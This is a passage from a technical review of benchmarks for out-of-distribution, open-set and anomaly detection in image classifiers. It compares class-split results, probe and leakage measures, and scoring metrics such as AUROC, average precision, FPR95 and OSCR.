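| Score | Unseen breeds, merged labels | Unseen breeds, separate labels | Non-dogs, merged labels | Non-dogs, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 51.4% | 74.0% | 81.1% | 95.2% |
| Nearest neighbour | 50.3% | 75.4% | 74.7% | 98.0% |

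All 15 detectors in the study scored between 50% and 53% on unseen breeds with merged labels, and between 59% and 77% with separate labels. The result held across three random choices of classes, where the softmax score averaged 50.1% with merged labels and 73.9% with separate ones. The nearest-neighbour score uses features rather than outputs, so its 50.3% with merged labels suggests that the network had dropped the breed differences before its last layer.

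The merged network arguably didn't fail. It was trained to label 100 breeds as dogs, and a husky is a dog, so accepting the husky is correct. If semantic shift means new labels that don't overlap with the old ones, an unseen breed isn't novel for this network. A builder who merges classes for convenience and then holds out a related class may be penalising a detector for correctly accepting it.

A classifier trained only to sort dogs by breed reaches 95.2% on non-dogs, so a network can flag things far outside what its labels cover. Long and colleagues explain that such images contain no breed information, which makes them easy to tell from any breed. The merged network reaches only 81.1%, but this doesn't show that finer labels are better for this purpose, because the merged network, unlike the breed network, had 99 non-dog classes with which it could confuse a new object.

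### Objects and drawing styles

A second experiment is the cleaner test because it changes the labels but keeps the same training images. DomainNet contains pictures of objects in six styles, including photographs, paintings and clip art. Long and colleagues used 300 kinds of object in five of the styles as known data. They trained one network to classify the images by object and another to classify them by style.

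The first test used 50 new kinds of object in the five known styles. With the maximum softmax probability as the score, the network trained on object labels had an AUROC of 75.1% and the network trained on style labels had 51.4%, although both used the same training pictures.

The second test showed the 300 known objects in the style left out of training. According to the strict form of the theory, a network trained on objects should be blind to this change. It wasn't always, as the table shows for three choices of the missing style:

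| New style | Object accuracy in new style | AUROC, trained on objects | AUROC, trained on styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickdraw (doodles) | 14.5% | 80.4% | 94.8% |
| Infograph (information graphics) | 21.9% | 76.2% | 82.4% |
| Clipart | 61.7% | 53.0% | 84.5% |

In the familiar styles, the network classified about 70% of the objects correctly. Long and colleagues argue that doodles also differ from the training pictures within the semantic difference space. Clip art of a dog keeps most of the features the network uses to recognise dogs, but a doodle lacks many of them, which lowers the network's accuracy and makes the picture look novel.

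This is plausible, and the accuracy figures support it, but it makes the theory less useful for prediction. Nobody can write down the semantic difference space of a ResNet-50, so a benchmark builder can't know before running the test that doodles differ within that space and clip art hardly does.

Detection can fail even when the training labels match the test. When doodles were the new style, the nearest-neighbour score of the network trained on styles averaged only 53.9% and varied by about 19 points between runs.

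### A probe for judging a benchmark

Since the space can't be written down, Long and colleagues measure what a trained network's features contain. Their probe works as follows:

1. Freeze the network after it has trained on the known classes.
2. Take half of the held-out images and an equal number of known ones, and compute their features.
3. Train a linear classifier on these features to tell held-out from known.
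4. Compute its AUROC on other images.

The probe learns from held-out examples, like the supervised reader that Balachandran uses to find leaks, so it isn't a detector. Long and colleagues interpret a very high score as a sign that the test is too easy to compare good detectors, and a very low score as a sign that the network may be unable, even in principle, to detect the held-out images.

They applied the probe to a standard ResNet-50 with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as known, and compared it with the best of ten detectors on each test set:

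| Test set | Probe | Best detector |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 99.8% | 97.9% |
| Textures | 99.3% | 97.5% |
| OpenImage-O | 97.1% | 93.8% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | 96.8% | 77.2% |
| NINCO | 93.6% | 85.2% |
| ImageNet-C (corrupted photographs of known classes) | 98.7% | 86.2% |
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs of known classes) | 66.5% | 58.9% |

The low probe score for ImageNet-V2 makes sense, since its makers collected new pictures of the same 1,000 classes and tried to follow the original procedure. The high scores are harder to interpret. Detectors do much worse on the hard part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark than on NINCO, even though the probe scores suggest it is easier. Long and colleagues therefore look at both probe and detector scores, and regard a high probe score with a low detector score as a sign that better detectors are possible.

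A less encouraging explanation for this gap is the contamination that Bitterwolf and colleagues found. Known classes appear in 41.6% of the images they checked, so a perfect detector of new classes would score only about 79%, and the best detector already scores 77.2%. The probe can reach 96.8% only if it also separates many pictures of known objects from ImageNet's own, perhaps by their source or because the known object is in the background. It does the same on ImageNet-C, where it scores 98.7% although the pictures contain no new classes.

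A high probe score therefore shows that the two groups of images differ in some way that the features record, but not that the difference is the class. This is less of a problem for a class split because both groups come from the same source, though the probe can still identify the held-out class from image backgrounds.

A low score can also be misleading, because the probe may have had too few training examples. On NINCO, the probe's score rose from 89.9% to 93.6% when the share of novel images used for training increased from 10% to 50%. In a CIFAR-10 split, the builder can easily avoid this problem by training the probe on the 5,000 official training images of each held-out class, which the benchmark doesn't otherwise use, and keeping all the test images for testing.

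### The claim that detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a much stronger claim than Long and colleagues. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that detectors based on a classifier trained only on known classes are misconceived, and that changing the score, dataset or model does not easily fix them.

A detector is supposed to determine whether an image comes from a different distribution than the training data. A distance-based detector tests whether the image's features are far from those of the training images, and a softmax-based detector tests whether the classifier is unsure which known label to assign. Li and colleagues say that these are different questions and give examples in which they have different answers.

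A ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) reached 95% accuracy. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, and when it was tested on dogs, their features overlapped almost completely with those of cats. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

A small network trained on only cars and trucks labelled many dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as for real trucks. In the linear theory, this network has a single direction, so every image falls on a line from car to truck, and these dogs fell near the truck end.

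**Known images with uncertain labels.** Some ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, so a classifier should be uncertain about their labels. When Li and colleagues restricted the known images to these photographs, the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6.

They also trained a linear classifier on features of known and novel images, much like Long and colleagues' probe, and used it to divide the Mahalanobis detector's errors into two main kinds. Some errors occur because the two groups' features are indistinguishable, and others because the features differ but the detector also counts many irrelevant directions. On ImageNet-OOD, keeping only the most useful directions raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But they needed the novel images to choose those directions, and the best choice for ImageNet-OOD made one network worse at detecting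 textures and plants.

Long and colleagues see the gap between probe and detector as room for improvement. Li and colleagues made similar measurements but think much of the gap can't be closed, because a detector has no advance information about which directions will matter.

They also examined several popular remedies:

- **Combining features and logits** helped on textures but gave no consistent gain elsewhere.
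- **Training on outliers**, images that the network learns to be unsure about, improved detection of most new classes. It also cut accuracy by more than 10% on known classes with a changed appearance.
- **Measuring uncertainty about the network's own weights** became less useful with more training data, because that uncertainty shrinks even though novel classes remain just as novel.
- **Adding an "other" class** worked only for novelties like the examples in it. A network with keyboards and porcupines as known classes, and cups and skyscrapers as "other", flagged bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.
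- **Larger networks and more pretraining data** helped slowly. With the largest model they tried, trained without labels on a huge image collection, their linear classifier still fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD.

### How far the claim holds

Li and colleagues establish that these detectors can fail because of how they are trained, but not how often they do. The smallest examples are close to the worst case, because a classifier with two or three known classes has only one or two directions between class centres. In the dog example, cats were also the only animal the classifier knew. The random CIFAR-10 splits have six known classes and often include animals among both the known and unknown classes. On those splits, Vaze and colleagues' maximum logit reached 93.6%. The breed network's 74% on unseen dogs is also well above chance, although the new breeds closely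 resemble the old ones.

Some of the larger-scale evidence is also open to question. Li and colleagues found that detectors did no better than chance on the "striped" class in Textures and took this as a sign of overconfidence about novel images. But some striped pictures show zebras, which are a known class, so confidence is sometimes justified. Li and colleagues also call the error left by their linear classifier "irreducible", though a nonlinear one might do better. When Long and colleagues replaced their linear probe with a small two-layer network, the score on NINCO rose from 93.6% to 96.2%. The error is also irreducible only for a given set of features, which different training could change.

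Still, their practical warning is sound. At thresholds that accepted 95% of known ImageNet images, detectors using the maximum softmax probability also accepted 66.5% of novel ones, averaged over 14 networks and three test sets. A detector can have a respectable AUROC and still miss most novel images at such a threshold.

Classifiers often flag objects they were never trained on, possibly because the features they learned to recognize are missing. This is Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis, and *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) reports results that fit it. The hypothesis would explain why a network trained only on dog breeds can reject a teapot, and why the three-class network accepted dogs, which have most of the features of a cat.

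*NECO* (2023) describes a related pattern. As training continues, the average feature vector of novel images approaches a right angle with the centre of every known class, so on average novel images resemble none of them. But this average can hide a novel class whose features overlap with those of a known class.

Labels can also help detect novel classes that closely resemble the known ones, although Li and colleagues' argument might suggest they would help least there. Du, Sun and Li (2024), in *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, compared training with and without the labels of the known classes. On CIFAR-100, labels raised AUROC by 12.3 points for near novel classes and by 6.06 points for far ones. Their explanation is that far classes are already separate from the known ones without labels, while near classes overlap with them until the labels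 separate the known classes from each other. In their example, learning to tell a Ragdoll from a Sphynx makes it easier to notice a Scottish Fold.

*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) measures most directly what training discards. It uses eight datasets that each contain one kind of picture, such as tissue slides, satellite images or food, and holds out about a third of the classes in each. In six of the eight, the trained network's features varied in about as many independent directions as there were known classes, out of 2,048 available. This is close to what the linear theory predicts, but for features rather than outputs.

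The loss was only partial, however. In 38 of 40 splits, novel images still varied more than known ones outside the main directions. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) offers a proof that training discards every feature that is the same across all the training images, but says that training may not compress features this fully in practice.

Yang and colleagues' results support both sides of the dispute:

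| Network and score | AUROC on held-out classes |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, maximum softmax probability | 73.0% |
| ResNet-50, Mahalanobis | 72.4% |
| DINOv2, trained without labels, Mahalanobis | 62.3% |
| ResNet-50 with extra training target, maximum softmax probability | 76.6% |
| ResNet-50 with extra training target, Mahalanobis | 77.6% |

The networks trained on labels beat DINOv2, a general-purpose network that Yang and colleagues used without further training. The extra target in the last two rows trains the ResNet-50 to also predict the parts of DINOv2's features that don't separate the known classes. This makes the ResNet-50 less likely to discard those parts, and it raises the scores by 4 to 5 points without any examples of the held-out classes. The result partly answers the claim that there is no easy fix, though it relies on a network trained on far more images. Li and colleagues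 agree that broad pretraining generally helps. Yang and colleagues still consider detecting new classes within one kind of picture largely unsolved.

Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, found some of the missing information in the features just before the last layer. Small weights in that layer suppress features that don't help to separate the known classes but could help to spot unknown ones. Their detector uses the features both before and after the weights are applied, and it outperformed earlier methods on several kinds of network.

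Balachandran replies to Li and colleagues and mostly agrees with them. In 19 tests without leaks, a supervised reader scored 87% to 100%, and no detector without access to novel examples matched it. But Balachandran points out that a poor score can also come from a faulty benchmark, as it did with the leaked memos, and that repairing the benchmark removes this kind of failure.

### Training matters beyond the labels

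Two networks trained on the same labels can differ in how well they detect out-of-distribution inputs. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 ResNet-50 networks trained with different recipes, using 21 detection methods. Among the more accurate networks, heavier distortion of the training images and other techniques that guard against overfitting made detection worse.

Researchers also disagree about whether packing the known classes tightly helps detection. In long training, the features of each class tend to shrink towards a single point, an effect called neural collapse. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, report that stronger collapse improves detection but makes the features less useful for other tasks. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that a training penalty for compact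 clusters harms detection. The linear theory doesn't settle this, because it describes which directions survive training, not how tightly the classes cluster along them.

A builder can measure the effect of the labels by training two networks with the same recipe on the same images, for example one on CIFAR-100's class labels and the other on its superclass labels. The builder should hold out whole superclasses, such as all the flowers. If only tulips were held out, they would be novel for the first network, but accepting them as flowers would be correct for the second.

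## Testing detectors that see no class labels

Anomaly detectors often learn from data collected while a machine was running normally, as *Deep One-Class Classification* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2018) points out. Usually nobody has sorted such data into classes. A class split can imitate this if the builder pools the training images of the known classes and gives them to the detector without labels. The builder then uses the labels only to choose which images go into the pool and to grade the results.

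Without labels there is no classifier, so the maximum softmax probability and the maximum logit are unavailable. A Mahalanobis detector can measure distance only from the centre of the whole pool. The detector's features have to come from raw pixels, a network trained on the pool with a task that needs no labels, or a network pretrained on other images. Most progress on these tests has come from changing the source of the features.

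### The one-class CIFAR-10 test

Ruff and colleagues ran ten tests on CIFAR-10, with each class in turn as the known one. Their method, Deep SVDD, trains a network to place every training image close to a fixed point c. It minimises

(1/n) × Σ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + a penalty on large weights

where φ(xᵢ) is the network's output for image i, and it scores a new image by its squared distance from c. To bring 5,000 different frogs to one point, the network should have to find what frogs have in common. But a network that outputs c for every possible image also minimises the distance, and it detects nothing. To prevent this, Ruff and colleagues fix c before training and remove the constant terms that would let the network ignore its input.

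Deep SVDD averages 64.8% AUROC over the ten classes. Kernel density estimation, which measures how densely the training images surround a new one in compressed pixel space, averages 64.9%. The deep network scores higher on seven classes but lower on deer, frogs and trucks. Ruff and colleagues note that most truck pictures divide into street and sky, and that the deer and frog pictures have similar overall colours, so pixel values already carry a good deal of information about these classes.

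Golan and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, gave the network a different task on the same ten tests. They made 72 versions of each training image by combining an optional mirror flip, nine shifts and four rotations, and trained a classifier to identify which transformation had produced each version. For a new image, the simpler of their two scores is the average probability the classifier gives the correct version. A network trained on horses learns what an upright horse looks like, which is less useful for identifying how a ship has been rotated. The full method averages 86.0%, with 95.5% for horses and 72.4% for cats.

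A small experiment with handwritten digits shows when the idea fails. With 8 as the known digit, 3 as the novel one and a mirror flip as the only transformation, the AUROC was 64.6%. A flipped 8 still looks like an 8, so the network could learn little from the task. The AUROC rose to 95.7% when 3 was the known digit and 8 the novel one. With 8 as the known digit and a seven-pixel shift instead of the flip, it was 91.9%.

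The next large gain came from pretrained networks. In *Generalist Multi-Class Anomaly Detection via Distillation to Two Heterogeneous Student Networks*, Park, Seo and Kim (2025) start from DINOv2 and train a second network to reproduce its summary of each known image. The second network was trained only on the known class, so its errors on other images serve as the anomaly score. A third network detects small local defects, but it contributes almost nothing on CIFAR-10.

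| Detector | Source of features | Average AUROC, one known class |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimation | Pixels | 64.9% |
| Deep SVDD | Trained on the known class | 64.8% |
| Golan and El-Yaniv | Trained on the known class | 86.0% |
| Nearest neighbour | Pretrained | 97.7% |
| Transformaly | Pretrained | 98.3% |
| Park and colleagues | Pretrained | 99.3% |

### Whether the test is saturated

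The nearest-neighbour score on pretrained features comes within 1.6 points of the best result without further training. The pretraining images include many animals and vehicles, so detectors that use these features can already separate the ten classes fairly well.

The choice of pretrained network can matter more than the choice of detector. In a harder test with five known classes, Park and colleagues report 93.6% for Transformaly with its usual network and 98.2% with DINOv2. Their own method, also with DINOv2, reaches 97.8%. Similarly, Xiao and Fan found that results on text depended largely on the quality of the language model's features, and that deep detectors did no better than older methods such as nearest neighbour.

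Networks trained only on the known class still have much room for improvement on this test. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to autoencoders, which compress an image to a short code and then try to reconstruct it. An image that the autoencoder reconstructs badly counts as anomalous. The paper's best version averages 71.7%, against 69.6% for the strongest other method in its main CIFAR-10 comparison. That comparison omits the 86.0% that Golan and El-Yaniv reached in 2018, also without pretraining.

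Some of these scores also benefit from labels. Yamaç and colleagues use a validation set that contains anomalies to choose which training checkpoint to keep. Ruff and colleagues tuned one of their baselines, a one-class support vector machine, on a tenth of the test images, and Golan and El-Yaniv tuned theirs on the test results. Both did this to give a rival method an advantage, which is less of a problem than favoring their own.

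### Are unrelated objects the right anomalies?

Ahmed and Courville discourage the one-class layout, including Golan and El-Yaniv's tests, partly because it relies on a dataset made for telling many objects apart. They also object that it lacks subtle anomalies. A bottle factory, for example, wants to find cracked bottles and is unlikely to encounter unrelated objects such as horses.

Park and colleagues' results support this objection. PatchCore, a detector designed for industrial inspection, has an AUROC of 99.2% on the product defects in MVTec-AD but only 64.1% on one-class CIFAR-10. Transformaly has the opposite pattern, with 84.0% on the defects and 98.3% on CIFAR-10, so a factory that chose between the two by their CIFAR-10 scores would get the one that is worse at detecting defects.

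GeneralAD, another recent detector, scores 99.2% and 99.3% on the two problems. But it trains on artificial anomalies that differ between them. For product defects, it distorts the features of a random patch of the image, and for CIFAR-10 it distorts those of all the patches. The user therefore has to know in advance roughly what kind of anomaly to expect.

Ruff and colleagues also ran a test closer to what Ahmed and Courville have in mind. They trained on 780 pictures of stop signs and tested on 270 more, plus 20 slightly altered to fool a classifier. Deep SVDD reached 80.3%. The pictures it rated most anomalous included some ordinary signs that were badly cropped or seen from odd angles, which a user might well want to know about.

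The best reasons to keep the layout are that it takes little effort to set up, has clear right answers and can be made harder without new photographs. A builder can hold out only close relatives of the known class, for example by training on one of Ahmed and Courville's 12 hounds and testing on the other 11. Golan and El-Yaniv ran a similar test with cats and dogs, using each in turn as the known class. Their method averaged 88.8%, while none of the five others they ran got above 53%. One of the five, the support vector machine on raw pixels, had averaged 62.0% on CIFAR-10, where most held-out classes are less similar to the known one. Such a test is a reasonable way to check whether a detector has learned one kind of object in detail, though it is still a poor guide to how well the detector would spot cracked bottles.

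### Several known classes in one pool

A pool of several classes is harder to describe than a pool of one class, such as frogs. Golan and El-Yaniv ran into this problem when they used the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100 as known classes. Their method reached 93.8% on trees but only 58.0% on invertebrates other than insects, a group that includes crabs, snails and worms.

Park and colleagues tested the same detectors with one known CIFAR-10 class and with five:

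| Detector | One known class | Five known classes |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 99.3% | 97.8% |
| GeneralAD | 99.3% | 93.9% |
| Transformaly | 98.3% | 93.6% |
| Nearest neighbour | 97.7% | 92.1% |
| Dinomaly | 90.4% | 71.5% |

The two columns also hold out different numbers of classes (nine in the first, five in the second), so the larger pool may not explain the whole drop. Still, two detectors that tie in the first column are nearly four points apart in the second. Park and colleagues also consider the second test more practical, because with a separate model for each class, someone has to know which model to apply to a new image.

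Yamaç and colleagues explain why an autoencoder trained on a mixed pool can miss anomalies. Suppose each image consists of two numbers, and the two known classes lie along the horizontal and vertical axes. A linear autoencoder that reproduces both axes perfectly also reproduces every other point in the plane, because each point is the sum of a horizontal part and a vertical part. The point (3, 4) is three units from the nearest known class, but its reconstruction error is zero.

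A nonlinear network could learn only the two axes, but training it to reconstruct known images doesn't force it to. In one experiment, an autoencoder trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7 also reconstructed 1s well. Changes designed to prevent this, along with a longer code, raised the AUROC from 86.6% to 92.9%.

### When the held-out class lies among the known ones

A detector that sees an unlabelled pool of nine classes and has to flag the tenth can do worse than guessing, with an AUROC below 50%. Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Testing the Test*. Nine classes with different backgrounds, poses and lighting spread widely through the feature space. The tenth class may lie in a crowded region near the middle, while many known images lie at the edges. A detector that measures distance or local density then rates the novel images as more normal than the known ones.

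They measure the overlap between classes with a neighbourhood leakage index. For each image, the index takes the k nearest other images and computes the share that belong to a different class:

leakage of image i = (neighbours of i with a different label) / k

The index is the average over all images. Here it is for six images on a line, with k = 2:

| Position | Class | Two nearest neighbours | Leakage |
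|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Bird | Bird, deer | 0.5 |
| 8 | Bird | Deer, deer | 1 |
| 10 | Deer | Bird, deer | 0.5 |
| 13 | Deer | Cat, deer | 0.5 |
| 14 | Cat | Deer, deer | 1 |
| 22 | Cat | Cat, deer | 0.5 |

The average is 4 / 6, or 0.67. Large classes in well-separated clusters would give an index near 0. Ten equally large classes scattered at random would give about 0.9, because nine in ten neighbours would belong to another class.

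Suppose the deer are novel, and a detector scores each image by its distance to the nearest known image other than itself. The deer score 2 and 1, while the birds and cats score 6 or 8. Every deer looks more normal than every known animal, so the AUROC is 0%. Holding out the cats instead gives 50%, and holding out the birds gives 75%.

Ascárate and colleagues summarise such results with three rates:

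- **Inversion rate:** the share of held-out classes with an AUROC below 50%. In the example it is one in three.
- **Near-random rate:** the share within five points of 50%, which is also one in three.
- **Direction instability:** 1 minus the share of classes on the more common side of 50%, without counting the near-random ones. One class is clearly above and one clearly below, so the result is 1 − 1/3, or 67%. If every class were clearly above 50%, it would be 0%.

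They ran the test on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. The features were either raw pixels or the codes of a variational autoencoder, a type of autoencoder that also keeps its codes close to a simple random distribution. They used three detectors. One was the nearest-neighbour score. Isolation Forest splits the data at random and treats images that are quickly separated from the rest as anomalies. Local Outlier Factor compares how crowded an image's surroundings are with those of its neighbours. Ten held-out classes and three detectors give 30 results for each row:

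| Dataset | Features | Leakage index | Inverted | Near random | Direction instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Pixels | 0.24 | 3% | 7% | 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Autoencoder | 0.23 | 23% | 23% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixels | 0.76 | 43% | 13% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | Autoencoder | 0.79 | 50% | 3% | 50% |
| Imagenette | Pixels | 0.78 | 43% | 43% | 63% |
| Imagenette | Autoencoder | 0.84 | 50% | 33% | 63% |

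On Fashion-MNIST pixels, 1 of 30 results was inverted, compared with 13 of 30 on CIFAR-10 pixels. Some of the inversions on Imagenette may be noise, because many of its results are within five points of 50%. On CIFAR-10's autoencoder features, only 1 of the 30 results is that close, so at least 14 of the 15 inversions are larger than five points.

The evidence that the index predicts inversions is weaker than it looks in the table. All six rows have an index near either 0.24 or 0.8. Within Fashion-MNIST, the autoencoder features have a slightly lower index than the pixels but seven inversions instead of one. The index seems useful for separating very clean splits from very mixed ones, but there is no sign yet that it can make finer distinctions.

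### Why reversing the score does not help

Whoever deploys a detector has to choose the direction of its score before knowing what the anomalies will be. An inverted result therefore can't be dismissed as a sign error, even though reversing the score would turn an AUROC of 30% into 70%. In the example above, reversing the score would raise the deer from 0% to 100% but lower the birds from 75% to 25%.

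Yamaç and colleagues report a real case, though it involves changes in image quality instead of new classes. They trained a variational autoencoder on sharp photographs and tested whether it could flag damaged ones. Its AUROC was 99.8% for added noise and 13.3% for blur. The autoencoder tends to lose fine detail, so it reconstructs blurred photographs, which have little detail, better than sharp ones. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC for blur to 86.7% but lower it for noise to 0.2%.

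Balachandran makes the same point about detectors in general. A detector fitted only to normal data has no information about where the novel class lies. Reporting the higher of the AUROC and 100% minus the AUROC therefore uses labelled anomalies that the detector is not supposed to have.

A better detector might put the novel images on the right side, but Ascárate and colleagues argue that a detector can get above 50% on a particular split by exploiting quirks of its classes, without learning any general notion of what is unusual. They conclude that results on a split with a high index reflect how the classes happen to overlap and are poor evidence of a general ability to detect anomalies.

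This is fair for what they tested, which was only three classical detectors on pixels and autoencoder codes. Pixel distance is a bad guide to what a photograph shows, as Ahmed and Courville had already demonstrated on CIFAR-10, where their pixel model scored near chance. With pretrained features, the nearest-neighbour score reaches 92.1% on a pool of five CIFAR-10 classes, so detection can work on a mixed pool of these photographs. Because the index depends on both the split and the features, a builder should compute it on the features that the detector uses. The builder should also publish the AUROC for every held-out class, since an average of 50% could come from ten results near 50% or from five at 20% and five at 80%.

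### The index does not find leaks

The neighbourhood leakage index doesn't show whether the held-out class has leaked into the detector's fit set. Balachandran checked this on the 52 tests used to validate the rule that compares a supervised reader with unsupervised detectors. In this version, the index was the share of each supposedly novel image's 50 nearest neighbours that belonged to the known classes. It averaged 0.087 on the tests with a leak and 0.094 on the others. Its AUROC for telling the two groups apart was 52%, compared with 99.5% for a score based on Balachandran's rule.

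The two checks detect different faults. The index rises when novel images sit among known ones in the feature space, whereas the leaked classes formed their own clusters. Removing the leaked class from the fit set fixes a leak, but separating a novel class from known ones that occupy the same region requires different features.

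## Scoring the detector and comparing methods

AUROC does not depend on how rare novel inputs are or on whether the classifier labels known inputs correctly. Average precision reflects the rarity of novel inputs, and the open-set classification rate reflects accuracy on known ones, but each has its own limitations.

### Precision and base rates

Recall is the share of novel inputs that a detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are novel. Precision depends on the base rate, the share of all inputs that are novel.

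Suppose a detector flags 80% of novel inputs and wrongly flags 5% of known ones:

| Base rate | Total inputs | Novel inputs flagged | Known inputs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 80 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 64% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 80 of 100 | 4,995 of 99,900 | 1.6% |

The detector and its AUROC are the same in both rows, but in the second row, someone checking the alarms would look at about 63 flagged images for every novel one. To reach 50% precision there, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 1,250 known inputs.

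For a recall r, a false alarm rate f and a base rate b,

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

If a paper gives r and f at a threshold, readers can use this formula to work out the precision for their own base rate. They can't estimate that rate from the share of novel images in a class split, because that share comes from the number of images in each class.

Some measures depend on an unstated base rate. *Hi-OSCAR* (2025), a system for recognising human activities, reports a "detection error" that is the unweighted average of the two error rates. This equals the share of wrong decisions only if half of all inputs are novel.

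### Average precision

Precision and recall describe a single threshold. Average precision combines all of them. Ahmed and Courville calculate it as

average precision = Σ precisionₖ × (recallₖ − recallₖ₋₁)

where k runs through the thresholds from strictest to loosest. A threshold adds to the sum only if it catches a novel image that the stricter ones missed.

In the five-image example used earlier for AUROC, the scores were 0.9 for the ship, 0.6 for the horse, 0.5 for the truck, 0.2 for the frog and 0.1 for the cat. Flagging only the ship gives a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%. To catch the truck as well, the detector also has to flag the horse, so recall rises to 100% but precision falls to 67%. The average precision is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 67%, or 83%, which happens to equal the AUROC.

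Now suppose there are ten cats, ten frogs and ten horses, with the same scores as before. AUROC is still 83%, but the detector has to flag all ten horses to catch the truck. Precision at that point is 2 in 12, and average precision falls to 58%.

Known images greatly outnumber novel ones in Ahmed and Courville's tests, so they consider AUROC too optimistic and report only average precision. An average precision is hard to interpret without the chance level. With the maximum softmax probability, they got 23.9% on their hound classes, where chance is 8.3%, and 21.2% on their spiders, where chance is 16.7%. The first result is nearly three times chance, while the second is only about 1.3 times chance.

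Average precision also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. A score of about 50% could come from a detector that finds half the novel images without a false alarm and almost none of the rest, or from one whose alarms are wrong half the time at every threshold.

### Errors at a fixed threshold

Many papers also report FPR95, the share of novel images that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of known ones. In FPR95, a "false positive" is a novel image that the detector accepts, whereas in Ahmed and Courville's definition of precision it is a known image that the detector flags.

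*TriScore* (2026), which introduces a new detector, reports AUROC and FPR95 for several class splits. With six CIFAR-10 classes known, the maximum softmax probability has an AUROC of 85.5% and an FPR95 of 70.4%. With 50 CIFAR-100 classes known, the figures are 80.5% and 54.9%. The first test is easier by AUROC but harder by FPR95, so AUROC alone isn't enough to choose a detector for someone who plans to accept 95% of known images.

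Bitterwolf and colleagues found that mislabelled test images inflate FPR95 on the Species dataset. When Rozumnyi and colleagues compared 11 common test sets before and after cleaning, the average FPR95 fell from 22.6% to 12.2%. The drop ranged from 0.7 to 25.1 points, so the errors also distort comparisons between test sets.

### The open-set classification rate

A system for open-set recognition has to accept a known image and also label it correctly. Dhamija, Günther and Boult introduced a measure of both in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018), and recent work such as *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026) still uses it. It takes two rates at each threshold:

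- **Correct classification rate (CCR):** the share of known test images that the system accepts and labels correctly.
- **False positive rate (FPR):** the share of novel test images that the system accepts.

The open-set classification rate is the area under the curve of the first against the second:

OSCR = ∫ CCR d(FPR), for FPR from 0 to 1

This is the probability that the system labels a random known image correctly and gives it a less anomalous score than a random novel image. It can't exceed the classifier's accuracy on known classes, however good the detector is.

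Suppose the classifier in the five-image example labels the cat and frog correctly but calls the horse a deer. The cat and frog both score lower than the truck and the ship, so four of the six pairs count and the OSCR is 67%. If it mislabels the frog instead of the horse, only three pairs count, because the horse scores higher than the truck, and the OSCR falls to 50%. Accuracy is 67% and AUROC is 83% in both cases. The first system is more useful because the image it misclassifies is the known image it is most likely to reject.

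*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* uses the open-set classification rate and says its authors "vigorously discourage" AUROC for open-set recognition, because AUROC ignores the labels. The choice can change which method wins. Vaze and colleagues compared the maximum logit with the open-set method ARPL+ on ImageNet:

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, easy / hard | OSCR, easy / hard |
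|---|---|---|---|
| ARPL+ | 78.2% | 79.3% / 74.0% | 66.3% / 63.0% |
| Maximum logit | 78.8% | 78.7% / 72.8% | 67.0% / 63.4% |

ARPL+ separates known from novel images slightly better, but the maximum logit system has the higher OSCR.

OSCR's weakness is that a low value could come from a poor classifier or a poor detector. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) trains on three of four seizure types at a time. Its best-documented detector uses the energy score, which combines all the logits and is usually close to the largest one. The OSCR on unknown seizures is 43.6%, but accuracy on the known types averages only about 65%. Even a perfect detector would therefore have raised OSCR only to about 65%, leaving about 35 of the 56 points missing from a perfect score.

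The area under the curve also includes thresholds that nobody would use. *SmoothOperator* (2026), a paper on distinguishing closely related classes, also reports the correct classification rate at the threshold where the system accepts 5% of novel images. In the seizure study, this rate was 17.5% for the energy score, which shows more clearly than the area how little the system could do under a strict limit.

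### Holding out each class in turn

Ahmed and Courville's full CIFAR-10 results show how much average precision depends on the held-out class. Each row is for one held-out class, with classifiers trained on the other nine, and chance average precision is 10%. The networks in the last column were also trained to predict how far an image had been rotated.

| Held-out class | Maximum softmax probability | ODIN | Maximum softmax probability, extra task |
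|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 49.1% | 53.0% | 50.4% |
| Bird | 46.6% | 50.6% | 51.5% |
| Airplane | 43.3% | 48.2% | 46.9% |
| Frog | 40.9% | 42.2% | 52.4% |
| Cat | 38.1% | 39.0% | 53.1% |
| Horse | 36.2% | 36.8% | 39.9% |
| Ship | 28.4% | 30.6% | 29.4% |
| Truck | 27.2% | 28.0% | 29.2% |
| Dog | 25.4% | 24.4% | 32.1% |
| Automobile | 14.1% | 13.5% | 17.4% |
| **Average** | **34.9%** | **36.6%** | **40.2%** |

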